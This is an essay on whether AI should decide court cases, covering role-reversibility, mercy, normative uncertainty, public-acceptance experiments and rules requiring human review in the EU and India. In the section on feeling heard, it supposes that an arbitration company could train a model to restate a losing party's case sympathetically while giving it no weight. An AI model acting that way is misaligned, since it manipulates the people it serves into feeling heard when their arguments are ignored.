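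An accurate prediction would also reflect the community's prejudices. If some juries would convict Henry Justus partly because he is Black, a model that predicts verdicts has to take his race into account, but a juror has a duty to ignore it. The three chatbots in North Carolina may have been poor predictors of a human jury and still have been right to acquit. A human juror who has a reasonable doubt must vote "not guilty" even when they expect everyone else to convict.

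## Why does Henderson want humans to decide even if machines decide better?

Stephen Henderson and Kiel Brennan-Marquez, law professors at the University of Oklahoma and the University of Connecticut respectively, argue that a machine's verdict would lack something even if it were always correct. They think that in a democracy, anyone who judges other people should be open to judgement by the same process, and a machine is not. This is a good reason to keep people in charge of criminal verdicts, but it doesn't help a court decide how many extra mistakes to accept in order to do so. They later added that nobody can automate mercy. That may be true, but it is a better argument for letting humans grant pardons than for keeping human judges.

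### Granting that machines decide better

People who defend human decision-makers usually point to disasters that humans have prevented. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) discuss two well-known examples in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*. In one, a Soviet warning system reported in September 1983 that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real attack would involve far more than five, and he reported a false alarm. He was right. The satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as launches.

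In the other example, from medicine, researchers in the 1990s trained programs on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that doctors could treat the rest at home. One program rated patients with asthma as lower risk. Those patients had died less often, but only because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care. A doctor would know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, and so could overrule the program and keep those patients in hospital.

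These cases support human control only while people catch errors that machines miss. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson accept the argument for now but expect it to "wear thin" as technology improves. It already has on some legal tasks, since GPT-5 applied the law correctly in every run of the car accident case, while federal judges did so about half the time. People can also add errors, and a more frightened officer than Petrov might have reported the missiles as real. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson therefore suppose that machines will one day make better decisions than people. They think there would still be a reason to keep human judges, which concerns what citizens owe one another rather than the quality of the results.

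### Trading places

Their argument has four steps:

1. In a democracy the people govern themselves, so applying a law to someone must be the community's own act.
2. It is the community's own act only if the people involved could trade places. Whoever judges could have been on trial, and whoever is on trial could have been the judge.
3. A machine cannot stand trial.
4. A machine's final decision is therefore not a democratic act, even if a human judge would have decided the same way.

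Brennan-Marquez and Henderson use the term "role-reversibility" for the possibility of the judge and the person judged trading places. In a review of their article for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, Frank Pasquale quotes what they think each side should be able to say to the other. The judge should be able to say that the decision "reflects constraints that we have decided to impose on ourselves", and the person judged should be able to describe the process as "one that we exercise ourselves". Citizens who had to accept a machine's verdict would be more like people waiting for an oracle to speak.

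Suppose a local magistrate fines the woman who rode her electric bicycle through the park. The magistrate may also use the park and could get a ticket there too, and the woman could apply to become a magistrate. If a model imposes the same fine, her complaint would be that nobody who has to live under the rule decided to apply it to her, even if she accepts how the model read the word "vehicle".

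Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could argue that a model's rulings wouldn't be democratic even if an elected legislature voted to let it decide. People might also vote to crown a king, and a fair vote would not turn the king's later commands into self-government. The comparison isn't perfect, because a legislature could switch the model off whenever it liked, which would give voters more control over the model than they have over a federal judge, who normally keeps the job for life. If self-government only requires citizens to control the system that makes decisions, a machine could be part of it. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson need the more demanding view that citizens must make the decisions themselves.

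### Robot jurors and robot defendants

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's model case is the criminal jury. A juror and a defendant could find their roles reversed next year. Knowing this, a juror may think, "there but for the grace of God go I". A professional judge is also subject to the law, but they think jurors respond to the act of judging "as humans, not as officials".

They argue that role-reversibility explains some of the jury's main features and is among the best reasons to keep it, though they do not claim that it is why juries began. Their argument does not depend on jurors being wiser than judges, because they think a jury trial is valuable even when a judge would have reached the same verdict. Chakravarti wanted members of the community to answer for punishing someone, and role-reversibility also requires that those members could face the same punishment.

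Brennan-Marquez and Henderson would accept robot jurors and judges once the legal system also has robot defendants. They would reject even a machine that understood the law and the defendant perfectly if no court could put it on trial. Davis's argument, by contrast, depends on whether a computer can have a point of view.

But it isn't obvious what would count as a robot defendant. A legislature could let prosecutors charge an AI system, much as they can already charge a company, but this would satisfy hardly anyone, because a trial threatens only a defendant with something to lose. Pasquale stresses that a robot could look remorseful on its way to jail without feeling anything. He also cites a warning by Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant that companies could use robots with legal responsibilities as "liability shields", shifting blame onto them for harm the companies caused.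 A true robot defendant would have to be a machine that punishment could harm. Whether such a machine could exist is partly a question about consciousness, which Brennan-Marquez and Henderson can avoid only while nobody seriously proposes to prosecute one.

### What the argument leaves open

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson treat role-reversibility as one value among several, and accept that accuracy may outweigh it. Suppose that in 10,000 trials, juries would convict 300 innocent people and a machine would convict 100. Keeping the juries would mean 200 more wrongful convictions. Under their argument, a court could decide that this is too many, but they give no method for deciding whether to set the limit at 200, 20 or two. Choosing that limit is the same kind of moral choice as setting Blackstone's ratio.

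It is also unclear who may waive role-reversibility. An innocent defendant would have good reason to choose the more accurate machine. If role-reversibility protects only the defendant, courts should presumably allow that choice, as American courts often let defendants waive a jury. But Brennan-Marquez and Henderson base role-reversibility on self-government, which belongs to everyone, so one defendant's consent may not be enough. In that case, an innocent defendant would have to accept a greater risk of prison to protect other people's self-government.

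They do not say which decisions need role-reversibility either, but a companion article, *Should Robots Prosecute and Defend* (2019), gives part of an answer. In it, Henderson argues that a machine could take over the whole job of a defence lawyer. Prosecutors are a harder case, because American prosecutors can decline to bring charges and courts can rarely review that choice. Henderson thinks this may be the kind of decision a person should make. But he adds that the benefits of automating prosecutors might outweigh the loss, since a judge or jury makes the final decision.

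That reassurance does little for the many defendants who plead guilty, because the prosecutor's choice of charge may matter more to them than anything that happens in court. If role-reversibility is needed wherever someone has real power over a defendant, it may be more important for prosecutors than for jurors.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson also acknowledge that existing courts often fall short of the ideal of role-reversibility. American federal juries exclude non-citizens and most people with felony convictions, though both can stand trial. The all-white jury that acquitted Emmett Till's killers in 1955 is a worse example. Those jurors could easily imagine themselves in the defendants' place, while Black people in the county could be put on trial but had no real chance of serving on a jury. Still, a court can become more role-reversible by admitting the people it has excluded, whereas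 better engineering would not make a machine liable to trial. This is the best answer to a critic who asks why a machine should have to meet a standard that courts have so often failed.

Many governments have reached a similar practical conclusion. According to *The right to human decision*, the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay have all endorsed a right to have important AI decisions reviewed by a person with authority to make the final decision. Some of these governments are not democracies, so role-reversibility can't be why all of them endorsed it. Pasquale, by contrast, thought that authoritarian legal systems were among the keenest on automated judgement. A person who reviews a machine's decision may also not really be the one making it, which is a separate problem.

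### The juror who could never be in the dock

Some jurors could never commit the crime they have to judge. In English law, only a woman can be guilty of infanticide, which means killing her own baby while the balance of her mind is disturbed after the birth. Men also sit on the juries in these trials. Likewise, most jurors who try a minister for taking bribes will never hold an office that anyone would pay to influence.

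If role-reversibility required jurors to be capable of the same crime, it would disqualify half the jury in an infanticide case and nearly every juror in the minister's. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson can avoid this by describing the roles more generally. A male juror can't commit infanticide, but he could face a murder charge in the same kind of court, and possibly prison.

The description cannot be too general, though. If a judge only had to answer to some official process, an AI model could qualify, because a regulator can inspect it and order its removal. To admit the male juror and exclude the model, the condition has to be something like being liable to criminal trial and punishment. That condition is reasonable, since the jury is using the power of criminal punishment. But it keeps less of the original idea, because the male juror may find it no easier than a machine would to imagine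 what happened to the mother, even though they are both subject to criminal law.

In other cases, only half of role-reversibility holds, because the judge could be judged but the defendant could not judge. A child of 12 can stand trial in England but cannot serve on a jury. A company can be a defendant but never a juror, though its employees can. A tourist accused of theft has no part in making or applying the local law. Few people would conclude that courts have no authority over these defendants. It seems more important that the judge could be judged than that the defendant could judge, and the first requirement is also the one that excludes machines.

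Civil cases further weaken the argument for role-reversibility. When two companies dispute the meaning of "other affiliates" in a contract, neither faces punishment, and the judge is unlikely to be in a similar dispute. Companies often agree to send such disputes to a private arbitrator from another country, who need not belong to either side's political community. If that is acceptable, agreeing to use a machine seems acceptable too. The argument is much stronger when the state is deciding whether to imprison someone who never agreed to the process.

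### Where mercy comes in

In their later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023), Henderson and Brennan-Marquez argue that role-reversibility matters because it makes mercy easier. They say a humane legal system needs mercy, and that mercy is "impossible, even in principle, to automate". They place their idea in a history of criminal justice from Anaximander to Aristotle to Seneca.

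These three philosophers had very different ideas of justice. In the best-known fragment of Anaximander, who lived in the sixth century BC, things pay one another a penalty for their injustice, as a debtor repays a loan. Aristotle added equity, which corrects a general law when it fits a particular case badly. Seneca, writing in Rome, went further and praised a readiness to punish less severely than one justly could.

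A judge who lets off the ambulance driver in the park is using equity rather than mercy, because the driver did nothing that the rule was meant to prevent and so deserves no fine. Mercy, on the usual definition, means treating people less harshly than they deserve. Markosian (2013), in *Two Puzzles About Mercy*, traces a problem with mercy to the medieval philosopher Anselm. If justice requires giving people what they deserve, a judge who shows mercy seems to be acting unjustly. Markosian also points out that people disagree wildly about which cases count as mercy.

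An act of clemency illustrates the disagreement. *Mercy*, a philosophical paper, describes an American drug offender named Jones, whose sentence President Obama cut in 2015 to the 16 years she had already served. He did the same for many other non-violent drug offenders. His reason was that the punishment "didn't fit the crime", so by his own account he was finally giving Jones what she deserved. That is equity, though most people would call it mercy.

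A machine could probably help a lot with equity. It could compare a prisoner's sentence with thousands of others and find people whom an outdated law had punished too severely. Presidents and their staff do this slowly and miss many cases. Only the stricter kind of mercy, which goes to someone who deserves the full punishment, could be impossible to automate.

Brennan-Marquez now seems to make a more cautious claim. In a February 2026 lecture on how people and machines should share responsibility in law, he argued that mercy is undeserved and that legal rules cannot fully explain it. The summary in UConn School of Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes mercy as "far harder to automate" than justice, which leaves open the possibility of automating it.

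### Leniency by quota

Posner and Saran found that sympathy had little effect on language models in controlled tests, but a developer could easily change that. Suppose a court instructs a model to halve the sentence of one guilty defendant in 20. Of 1,000 guilty defendants, 50 would spend less time in prison than they deserved. The court would have automated leniency, but it is unclear whether that leniency would count as mercy.

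It depends partly on how the model chooses the 50. If it chooses at random, nobody has looked at these people and decided to spare them. *Mercy* argues that a merciful act requires both an intention to benefit the person and a motive for harshness that the merciful person overcomes, and a random number generator has neither.

The model could instead choose the defendants who show the most remorse or have the sickest children. The choice would then have reasons, but the court would in effect have a rule that such defendants receive half the normal sentence. A defendant who met the conditions could demand the reduction and appeal if the model refused it, but nobody is supposed to be able to demand mercy. So the quota appears to produce either a lottery or a rule, which is probably the best argument that mercy can't be automated.

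A human judge faces much the same choice, however. If a judge spares one thief because he is sorry, and sends an equally sorry thief to prison the next day, the second thief may reasonably call the difference arbitrary. If she spares them both, she is following an unwritten rule. Defenders of mercy can answer that some reasons permit leniency without requiring it, so remorse may give the judge a good reason to be lenient even though she would do no wrong by imposing the full sentence. But a model could also take a defendant's remorse and illness into account, with no quota, and reduce the sentence in some cases and not in others.

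The remaining difference is the judge's state of mind. She may be angry about the crime and set her anger aside, whereas a model may have no anger to overcome. If mercy by definition includes that inner struggle, a machine without feelings cannot be merciful, however many sentences it reduces. But this conclusion follows from the definition, so it is little help to a court deciding whether to use the machine. A prisoner released two years early gains the same two years whether a judge or a machine reduced his sentence. He might still value knowing that a person who could have kept him in prison chose not to, and some victims might too.

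A legal system could keep that human choice without human judges. Machines could decide guilt and set sentences, while a governor or a panel of citizens kept the power to pardon. A panel would fit the argument better, since courts could pick its members like jurors, and the people granting mercy might one day need it themselves.

Some legal theorists think the law would be better without mercy. *Mercy in Context* quotes Jeffrie Murphy, who condemned it as "a product of morally dangerous sentimentality", and Dan Markel, who argued that it undermines "a basic norm of reciprocity and fair dealing". Markel's objection is awkward for Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, because they also base their argument on reciprocity. If the community chose the law, a judge who spares a guilty person may be overriding the community's decision. The essay also lists several defenders of mercy, including the philosophers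 Martha Nussbaum and Antony Duff.

Another risk of linking mercy to role-reversibility is that it will often go to defendants who already have the most advantages. People find it easiest to imagine themselves in the place of someone like them, and studies have found that jurors tend to favour defendants whose backgrounds resemble their own. A juror who thinks "that could have been me" about a student from a good family may not think it about a homeless man. A quota would at least avoid that bias if the model chose at random.

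### Reaching the same ends another way

The most direct reply comes from Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), who imagined the syntax monster. *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* argues that role-reversibility is a formal ideal that serves more substantial ends. Human judges may have to be role-reversible to achieve those ends, but AI judges might achieve them by other means. If so, it would be a mistake to require role-reversibility of AI judges just because human judges need it.

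One reason to make judges live under the law is to stop them from imposing burdens on others that they would never accept themselves. A parent uses a similar check by having one child cut a cake and the other choose first. The child who cuts has to be fair because she may get the smaller piece. A machine has no stake in the cake, so it can cut evenly without facing that risk. Likewise, a machine that judges cases would not need this check, because it has no taxes to avoid or friends to protect.

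But the people who build and run the machine have interests. An official could instruct it to be harsh on crimes that officials never commit, so some version of role-reversibility might still have to apply to whoever writes the instructions. Afrouzi's reply also works only if role-reversibility is valuable for what it achieves, whereas Brennan-Marquez and Henderson hold that it is valuable in itself, even if it does nothing for accuracy. Citizens might be perfectly equal under an AI judge, since none of them would have power over the others in court, but Brennan-Marquez and Henderson want citizens to share equally in the power to judge.

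Afrouzi is still a critic of AI judges, since the syntax monster was part of an argument against them. Two critics can therefore reach the same conclusion even though one rejects the other's main argument for it.

Arbel is more dismissive, calling role-reversibility "a quaint theory" in a footnote to his study of simulated reasonable people, but he does not explain what is wrong with it. In another footnote, he objects that such commentary mistakes AI's pattern recognition for judgement. This is an odd criticism of Brennan-Marquez and Henderson. If a model only recognises patterns, someone else has to do the judging, and they explain who that should be. Arbel wants courts to use models as "adjuncts, not arbiters", so all three would probably run a courtroom in much the same way.

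### A right to a good decision

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asks why anyone should have a right to a human decision. He considers four possible grounds: accuracy across the population, each person's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, the quality of the state's reasoning about individuals, and harmful effects on other people. He concludes that none of them justifies a general right to a human decision, and that people should instead have a right to a well-calibrated machine decision that also respects due process, privacy and equality.

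In statistics, a tool is well calibrated if its probabilities match what happens. If it gives each defendant in a group a 20 per cent chance of missing trial, about 20 per cent of the group should miss it. Huq's right entitles people to be assessed by a sound system but does not guarantee the correct result in every case. In Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?*, he applies this to students who object to grades given by an algorithm. He argues that individual appeals would tend to make the outcome more regressive than leaving the grades alone, even if the machine makes errors. He would rather let students challenge systematic faults in the algorithm, because fixing them would also help students who never complained.

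Cary Coglianese supports this view in *A Right to a Better Decision*, published in The Regulatory Review, quoting Huq's advice to aim for "better machines rather than their substitution with humans". Huq does not want governments to automate everything at once, and accepts that people may remain better at some decisions.

Huq's argument is persuasive about bail forecasts, where a court makes a prediction and can later check whether it was right. Most people in jail awaiting trial would presumably prefer an accurate forecast to a human one. The argument is less clearly an answer to Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, who already assume that the machine is better. Role-reversibility does not fit neatly under any of Huq's four grounds. It comes closest to the interest in taking part, but that usually means the defendant's chance to be heard, and a machine could receive a defendant's evidence and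 respond to it at length. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson are concerned with the whole community's part in the decision, so someone could accept Huq's argument about bail and still want people to decide guilt.

### When nobody knows what is right

A right to a better decision assumes that somebody knows what "better" means. Dworkin's imaginary judge, Hercules, has unlimited time and ability and always finds the best reading of the law. In *Hardwiring Hercules?*, Cox (2026) argues that judges and engineers often don't know what "better" means. Cox calls this problem normative uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what one ought to do, and it can remain after every fact is known. A driverless car might calculate exactly how badly each possible crash would injure each person, and its designers could still be unsure whom it should protect.

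Cox first uses this idea against a common argument for human judges, which is that a judge can give the real reasons for a ruling and a machine can't. A judge might be 60 per cent sure that a thief deserves ten years in prison and 40 per cent sure that he deserves only two. She thinks that giving ten years to someone who deserves two would be five times as bad as the opposite mistake. If the opposite mistake counts as 1, the expected wrong is 0.4 × 5 = 2 for the long sentence and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for the short one. She should therefore choose two years, although she thinks ten is more likely to be right.

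The judge's written opinion will probably argue that two years is the correct sentence, which she doesn't quite believe. She has no prejudice to hide and has acted rationally, yet her stated reasons don't match her actual ones. Cox concludes that requiring the two to match gives no reason to prefer even a well-behaved human judge to a machine. The judge could admit her doubts in the opinion, though, and perhaps more judges should.

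Cox then uses the same idea to criticise those who favour machines. They tend to assume that people who are unsure which rule is right should pick one and build it into the machine. If the thief's judge did this, she would follow the view she thinks more likely and impose ten years, ignoring how bad a mistake would be. Picking one view also causes trouble when two sentences are equally good on that view but one of them is a serious injustice on a rejected view. The machine's rule would give no basis for avoiding that sentence, even though the other would be just as good by the same rule.

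A developer could reduce this problem by building the uncertainty into the machine, and Cox notes that some engineers are working on systems that can answer "I don't know". A language model could also weigh several moral views in a single case. But someone would still have to decide how widely each answer should apply, which Cox calls the scope of choice and considers the central question in the debate. People can settle their uncertainty once for thousands of cases, separately for each case, or even for each issue within a case.

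The scope can change who wins. Suppose a tenant sues her landlord for entering with little warning. She should win only if the notice was unreasonable and the harm deserves compensation. The judge finds three moral views equally plausible.

| | Was the notice unreasonable? | Does the harm deserve compensation? | Should the tenant win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| View A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| View B | Yes | No | No |
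| View C | No | Yes | No |
| Chance that the answer is yes | 2 in 3 | 2 in 3 | 1 in 3 |

If the judge decides the issues one at a time, she will probably answer yes to both and rule for the tenant. If she considers the case as a whole, she will rule for the landlord. Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described a similar paradox in courts where several judges vote. Computing power, however great, would not show which method is right.

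Cox does not claim to know the best scope for every kind of decision. Designers of driverless cars have to choose a rule in advance because there is no time to debate on the road, but the point of a trial may be to work through hard cases. This offers a reason for Henderson's conclusion that does not depend on anyone trading places. A jury's verdict settles one case and binds no other jury, so a community that is unsure how much force is reasonable in a bar fight can give different answers while it decides. A model might also judge each case separately, but any mistake in how it judged bar fights would be repeated in every court that used it.

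## Would people accept rulings and laws made with AI?

Americans tend to rate a ruling as less fair, with less moral authority, when researchers tell them a machine made it or helped write it. The difference in perceived fairness is about half a point on a seven-point scale, and it disappears for most groups if a human judge reviews the machine's recommendation, even briefly. In Kenya, people rated rulings based on a computer's legal research as highly as rulings based on a person's. These ratings help predict whether people would cooperate with courts that use AI, but they are poor evidence of whether those courts would be fair.

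AI already contributes to some rulings and laws. Avery gives the example of Lord Justice Birss, an English appeal judge who asked ChatGPT to summarise an area of law and put the result in a ruling. He already knew the answer and called the tool "jolly useful". In Massachusetts, a state senator introduced a bill, partly drafted by a generative model, to regulate generative AI.

### The same ruling with a different author

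Donald Regan wrote that law has a "halo", meaning that people feel it has a claim on their respect. *AI and the Erosion of Law's Moral Authority* (Avery, 2025) tested whether AI weakens this halo. Participants read about a court ruling on what a statute allows people to do in a public park. In one version the judges worked alone, and in another they used AI for research. In a third, AI did the research and wrote the opinion, and the judges only approved it. The text of the ruling was the same in all three versions.

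In *AI and the Erosion of Law's Moral Authority*, participants gave a ruling written by AI less moral authority than one made without AI. They also thought it less able to influence moral beliefs and less connected to what society accepts. A ruling for which AI did only the research fell between the two. An experiment on statutes in the same paper produced the same order.

Avery uses the middle result to argue against people who think AI is harmless as long as judges stay in charge. But none of these versions had a human clerk do the research or write the opinion, so some of the penalty may be for relying on anyone else's work rather than for using AI. Avery acknowledges that the samples were modest and the studies relied mainly on surveys.

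*The Rule of Law or the Rule of Robots?* reports an experiment comparing AI with a human assistant. A representative sample of 2,246 Kenyans each read four short cases in which a court relied on legal research by either a person or a "special computer program". In one case, a man rides a motorcycle taxi into a shopping mall to stop a violent attack, although a rule meant to protect shoppers forbids it. Participants rated the rulings' legitimacy 3.49 out of 5 on average when a computer had done the research and 3.51 when a person had. The results were about 25 times more likely if the type of assistant made no difference than if it made one.

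The Kenyans rated rulings that followed a rule's purpose higher (3.59) than rulings that followed its wording (3.40), so they were not simply ignoring the details. Kenya's courts have a backlog of about 500,000 cases, which may make people there more willing to accept help from a computer. The experiment measured legitimacy, which is not quite the same as moral authority, and it did not test a machine that made the decision itself.

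### A fairness gap of half a point

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia's *Having Your Day in Robot Court* tested how fair people think it is for a machine to decide a case. In 2020, the researchers gave 1,710 Americans one story each about a man who loses his case. He fails to get a refund for a camera, is refused bail on a drugs charge, or receives the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The researchers varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether the man had a hearing, and whether anyone could work out how much each factor had counted in the decision. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

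An algorithm scored 0.47 points lower than a human on average. The gap was 0.35 points for the refund, 0.41 for bail and 0.56 for the sentence, but the differences between these gaps could be due to chance. So the experiment gives little support to the idea that people accept machines for small claims and object only when liberty is at stake.

In 2021 the researchers repeated the bail story with 5,086 people, and the gap was 0.58 points. The table shows average ratings implied by their results. The two pairs of columns divide the same participants in different ways.

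| Who decided on bail | No hearing | Hearing | Hard to follow | Easy to follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.59 | 4.95 | 4.60 | 4.94 |
| Algorithm | 4.08 | 4.30 | 4.06 | 4.32 |

Human and algorithmic decisions both seemed fairer when there was a hearing and when the decision process was easy to follow. Neither feature helped the algorithm detectably more or less than it helped the human. Chen and colleagues conclude that courts could make up for the gap between AI and human judges by giving an AI judge both features. If the two effects add together, an algorithm with both would score about 4.4 for perceived fairness, the same as a human with neither, but a human with both would score about 5.1.

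The researchers also estimate that beliefs about accuracy account for 29 per cent of the gap and beliefs about thoroughness for 27 per cent. Whether the decision-maker understood John's perspective accounts for 12 per cent, and whether John felt able to voice his arguments for only 2 per cent. This suggests that people might accept AI judges if they thought them accurate. However, the story had already described both the human and the algorithm as very accurate, so telling people that an AI judge is accurate may not be enough to convince them. The estimates also assume that beliefs about accuracy affect ratings of fairness, but someone who dislikes the idea of a machine judge may rate it lower on both.

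Explaining decisions also seems to help outside court. Henning and Langenbach (2026) report in *Bridging the Human–AI Fairness Gap* that giving reasons makes public decisions seem fairer.

A human reviewer seems to help more than a hearing or a clearer process. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with 7,651 participants, added a court in which a judge reviews an algorithm's recommendation and has the final say. The judge's review closed the fairness gap completely among white and conservative participants, even when the judge barely looked at the case. It closed only part of the gap among Black liberals.

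*Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap* (Tinbergen Institute, 2025) summarises an earlier version of the study, which found a smaller gap between human and robot courts among Black participants than among white participants. This may be because Black Americans have less reason to trust human courts, so a human judge reassures them less.

### Would a perfect imitation still be law?

Avery thinks these experiments point to a deeper problem, and describes it using the philosopher David Chalmers's distinction between the "easy" problems of explaining how the brain works and the "hard" problem of why there is any experience at all. Avery's easy problems include accuracy, bias and transparency, which may be very difficult, but people can at least imagine solving them. The hard problem is whether law made by a machine could have the full authority of law made by people, even if the machine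 imitated human legal reasoning perfectly. Nobody doubts that an operation is surgery when a robot performs it as well as a surgeon, but law may be different if its authority depends on how people make it.

Avery sorts the philosophical arguments into two groups. The first concerns the first-person point of view, which Davis thinks moral judgement requires and computers lack. The second holds that law gets its authority from deliberation, in which people give reasons to one another. For the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, a legal norm is valid only if everyone it affects could agree to it in a reasoned discussion. Frank Pasquale argues that due process requires a person to hear the parties and answer them. Avery's example is a woman who contests a fine and receives a correct written decision from a machine. A hearing is also supposed to give her someone who listens and takes responsibility.

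The deliberation argument is strongest against a legislature that lets a model write a compromise instead of negotiating one, since negotiation is how opposing groups get a say. It is weaker if a model writes the first draft and elected members then debate, amend and vote on it. In the woman's case, a perfect imitation would ask her questions and respond to each argument, so the only complaint left would be that it isn't a person who can be held accountable for the decision.

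Avery also compares two identical apples. People see one as food worth keeping, but nobody reacts that way to the other. Avery suggests that, without some other explanation, an observer might conclude that the second object is not really an apple. Likewise, a text that reads like law but lacks the halo may not be law in the full sense.

In the experiments, though, the researchers told participants that a machine was involved, so the ratings may reflect prejudice against machines. If people in 1950 had given a judicial opinion less moral authority when told that a woman wrote it, that would have been evidence of prejudice, and the opinion would still have been law. Distrust of machines may be better founded than distrust of women judges, but the ratings alone can't show that.

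A legal positivist would reply more simply that a text is valid law if the right officials adopt it by the right procedure, whoever drafted it. Avery answers that this covers validity but not whether the people governed by the law see it as legitimate. That is true, but it makes the problem less mysterious, because whether people would respect machine-made law is a question for surveys, and whether they should is a moral question of the kind that Henderson and Brennan-Marquez address.

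### What judges would hand over

For *Interacting with AI at Work*, Solovey, Flanagan and Chen (2025) held hour-long focus groups with 12 British judges: five from the UK Supreme Court, one from the Court of Appeal, five from the High Court and one from a county court. The judges saw uses for AI in nearly every part of their work, mainly to save time and money, but most wanted to make the decisions themselves.

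The tasks judges would hand over to AI depended on the court. Appeal judges receive facts that a lower court has already found, and one called setting them out again "extremely tedious". In a trial court, finding the facts may require deciding who is lying, and the judges would not delegate that. Supreme Court justices mostly write their own rulings and did not want AI to do it, but judges saw more use for AI drafts in busy lower courts. The judges also liked the idea of AI producing versions of rulings for the public or for children.

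The stakes mattered too. One judge could accept a "cheap and cheerful" AI tool for a £500 dispute over a used car, but struggled to see a role for AI in decisions to imprison someone or take their children away. Another thought society might insist on a human decision about removing children even if AI would decide better. That view is close to Henderson's, but the judge added that people's expectations could change after 15 years of AI decisions elsewhere.

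Some of their reasons concerned the quality of rulings. One judge said that a good judge notices when logic is leading to an unjust result and looks for a humane way out. Another pointed out that Supreme Court justices discuss each case together, and said "we can't have a room of robots doing that". Courts could have several models discuss a case, as the North Carolina mock trial did, but models often agree too much for this to add many points of view.

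The group was small and senior, and it included only one judge from the county courts, where cheap AI rulings would probably appear first. Judges also have a professional interest in thinking that people need them. Still, they know the work, and their willingness to give up the tedious parts suggests that they weren't just defending their jobs.

### Feeling heard

Several of the judges said that people get comfort or catharsis from a human hearing. A losing party can move on if they feel heard and understand why they lost. Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan who now leads the American Arbitration Association, disagrees that this requires a human judge and argues that an AI arbitrator can make parties feel heard where busy courts do not. Her association offers an AI arbitrator whose decisions must be approved by a human arbitrator.

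The bail experiment partly supports her. A hearing before a computer raised the algorithm's fairness rating by 0.23 points, so participants saw some value in it. But the algorithm with a hearing (4.30) still scored below the human without one (4.59), which is roughly the comparison McCormack has in mind. The participants were onlookers who read a few paragraphs about John. Someone who has waited a year for ten minutes with a distracted judge might feel differently, and so might someone who has just lost custody of a child because of a computer's ruling. Surveys of people who have had an AI arbitrator decide their disputes would be much better evidence, especially if they included people who lost.

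Even those surveys would measure whether people felt heard, not whether their arguments affected the decision. As Chen and colleagues note, earlier research found that people may consider a procedure fair because they had a chance to speak, even when what they said had little influence. A language model could restate a losing party's case clearly and sympathetically and then give it no weight. A human judge could do the same, but a company that sells arbitration could train its model to do it every time.

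### What acceptance proves

Public acceptance matters because people who think a court treated them fairly are more likely to recognise its authority and accept its decision. A court that used accurate AI and lost the public's cooperation might do more harm than good. But people can reject a fair process or accept an unfair one. Worryingly, the 2026 follow-up found that most people were as satisfied with a judge who hardly looked at a case as with one who reviewed it carefully. Chen and colleagues use "human-washing" for the danger that a nominal human reviewer makes a flawed algorithm look acceptable.

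People may also want an AI to make decisions and still be less happy with the decisions it makes. *Ruled by robots* (2024) reports an online experiment about redistributing money, in which more than 60 per cent of participants preferred an algorithm to a human as the decision-maker. Yet participants rated the humans' decisions more favourably, and their ratings depended mainly on their own material interests and ideas of fairness. A court could therefore get different answers if it asked people beforehand whether they wanted an AI judge and afterwards how they felt about its rulings.

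Attitudes may change as AI becomes more familiar. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia collected their data before ChatGPT existed, when few people had talked with a capable AI. The 2026 follow-up still found a gap, so familiarity has not removed it. Avery considers the objection that courts already use AI without any measurable loss of public trust, and replies that much of this use is recent and hidden from the public. If so, trust could fall when people find out, particularly through a wrongful conviction.

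## Does a human in the loop keep the decision human?

A human in the loop is a person who must make or approve a decision that a machine has prepared. Most rules on AI in courts rely on one, but the evidence that this arrangement works is weak. Judges often ignore machine predictions, and in the best study of their overrides, most judges did worse than the program they overruled. However, some overrides reflect mercy or fairness rather than a different prediction, so less accurate predictions don't always mean the judge decided badly. A person's approval keeps a decision human only if they have worked out their own answer, which takes much of the time the machine was supposed to save.

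### What the rules require

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions, for instance where national law authorises the decision and protects the person's interests. A separate directive sets a similar limit for police and criminal justice.

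The GDPR restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which leaves a gap because an official who signs whatever the machine recommends is still formally involved. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice partly closed that gap. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sold banks a score for how likely a customer was to repay a loan. The bank made the formal decision, but the court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, if judges almost always sign an AI's draft ruling, producing the draft might count as making the decision.

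The EU's AI Act treats as high-risk any AI system that helps a court to research or interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to the facts, but not one that only does administrative work such as removing names from judgments. The people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough) and disregard or reverse its output. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment described in The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used by courts.

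India may be stricter. In June 2026 its Supreme Court released draft rules that would prohibit judges in all the country's courts from reaching an outcome by algorithm alone, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Can Assist, Not Decide Cases, Says SC Draft Rules* (2026). Courts would audit their AI tools every year, and a committee could suspend a tool after a violation. Outlook India's *Supreme Court's AI Rules Explained* adds that the rules would not let AI decide bail or whether a witness is credible. The draft followed a case in which three of the judgments cited to the court did not exist.

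The draft text from the Supreme Court of India defines the "adjudicatory function" broadly, to include recording evidence and framing the issues as well as giving judgment. This is sensible, because whoever frames the issues has often largely decided them. Free Press Journal's *Using AI In The Courts* reports that the High Court of Gujarat, an Indian state, had already banned AI from legal reasoning and from drafting judgments. These limits rule out uses of AI that could help courts work through India's roughly 50 million pending cases.

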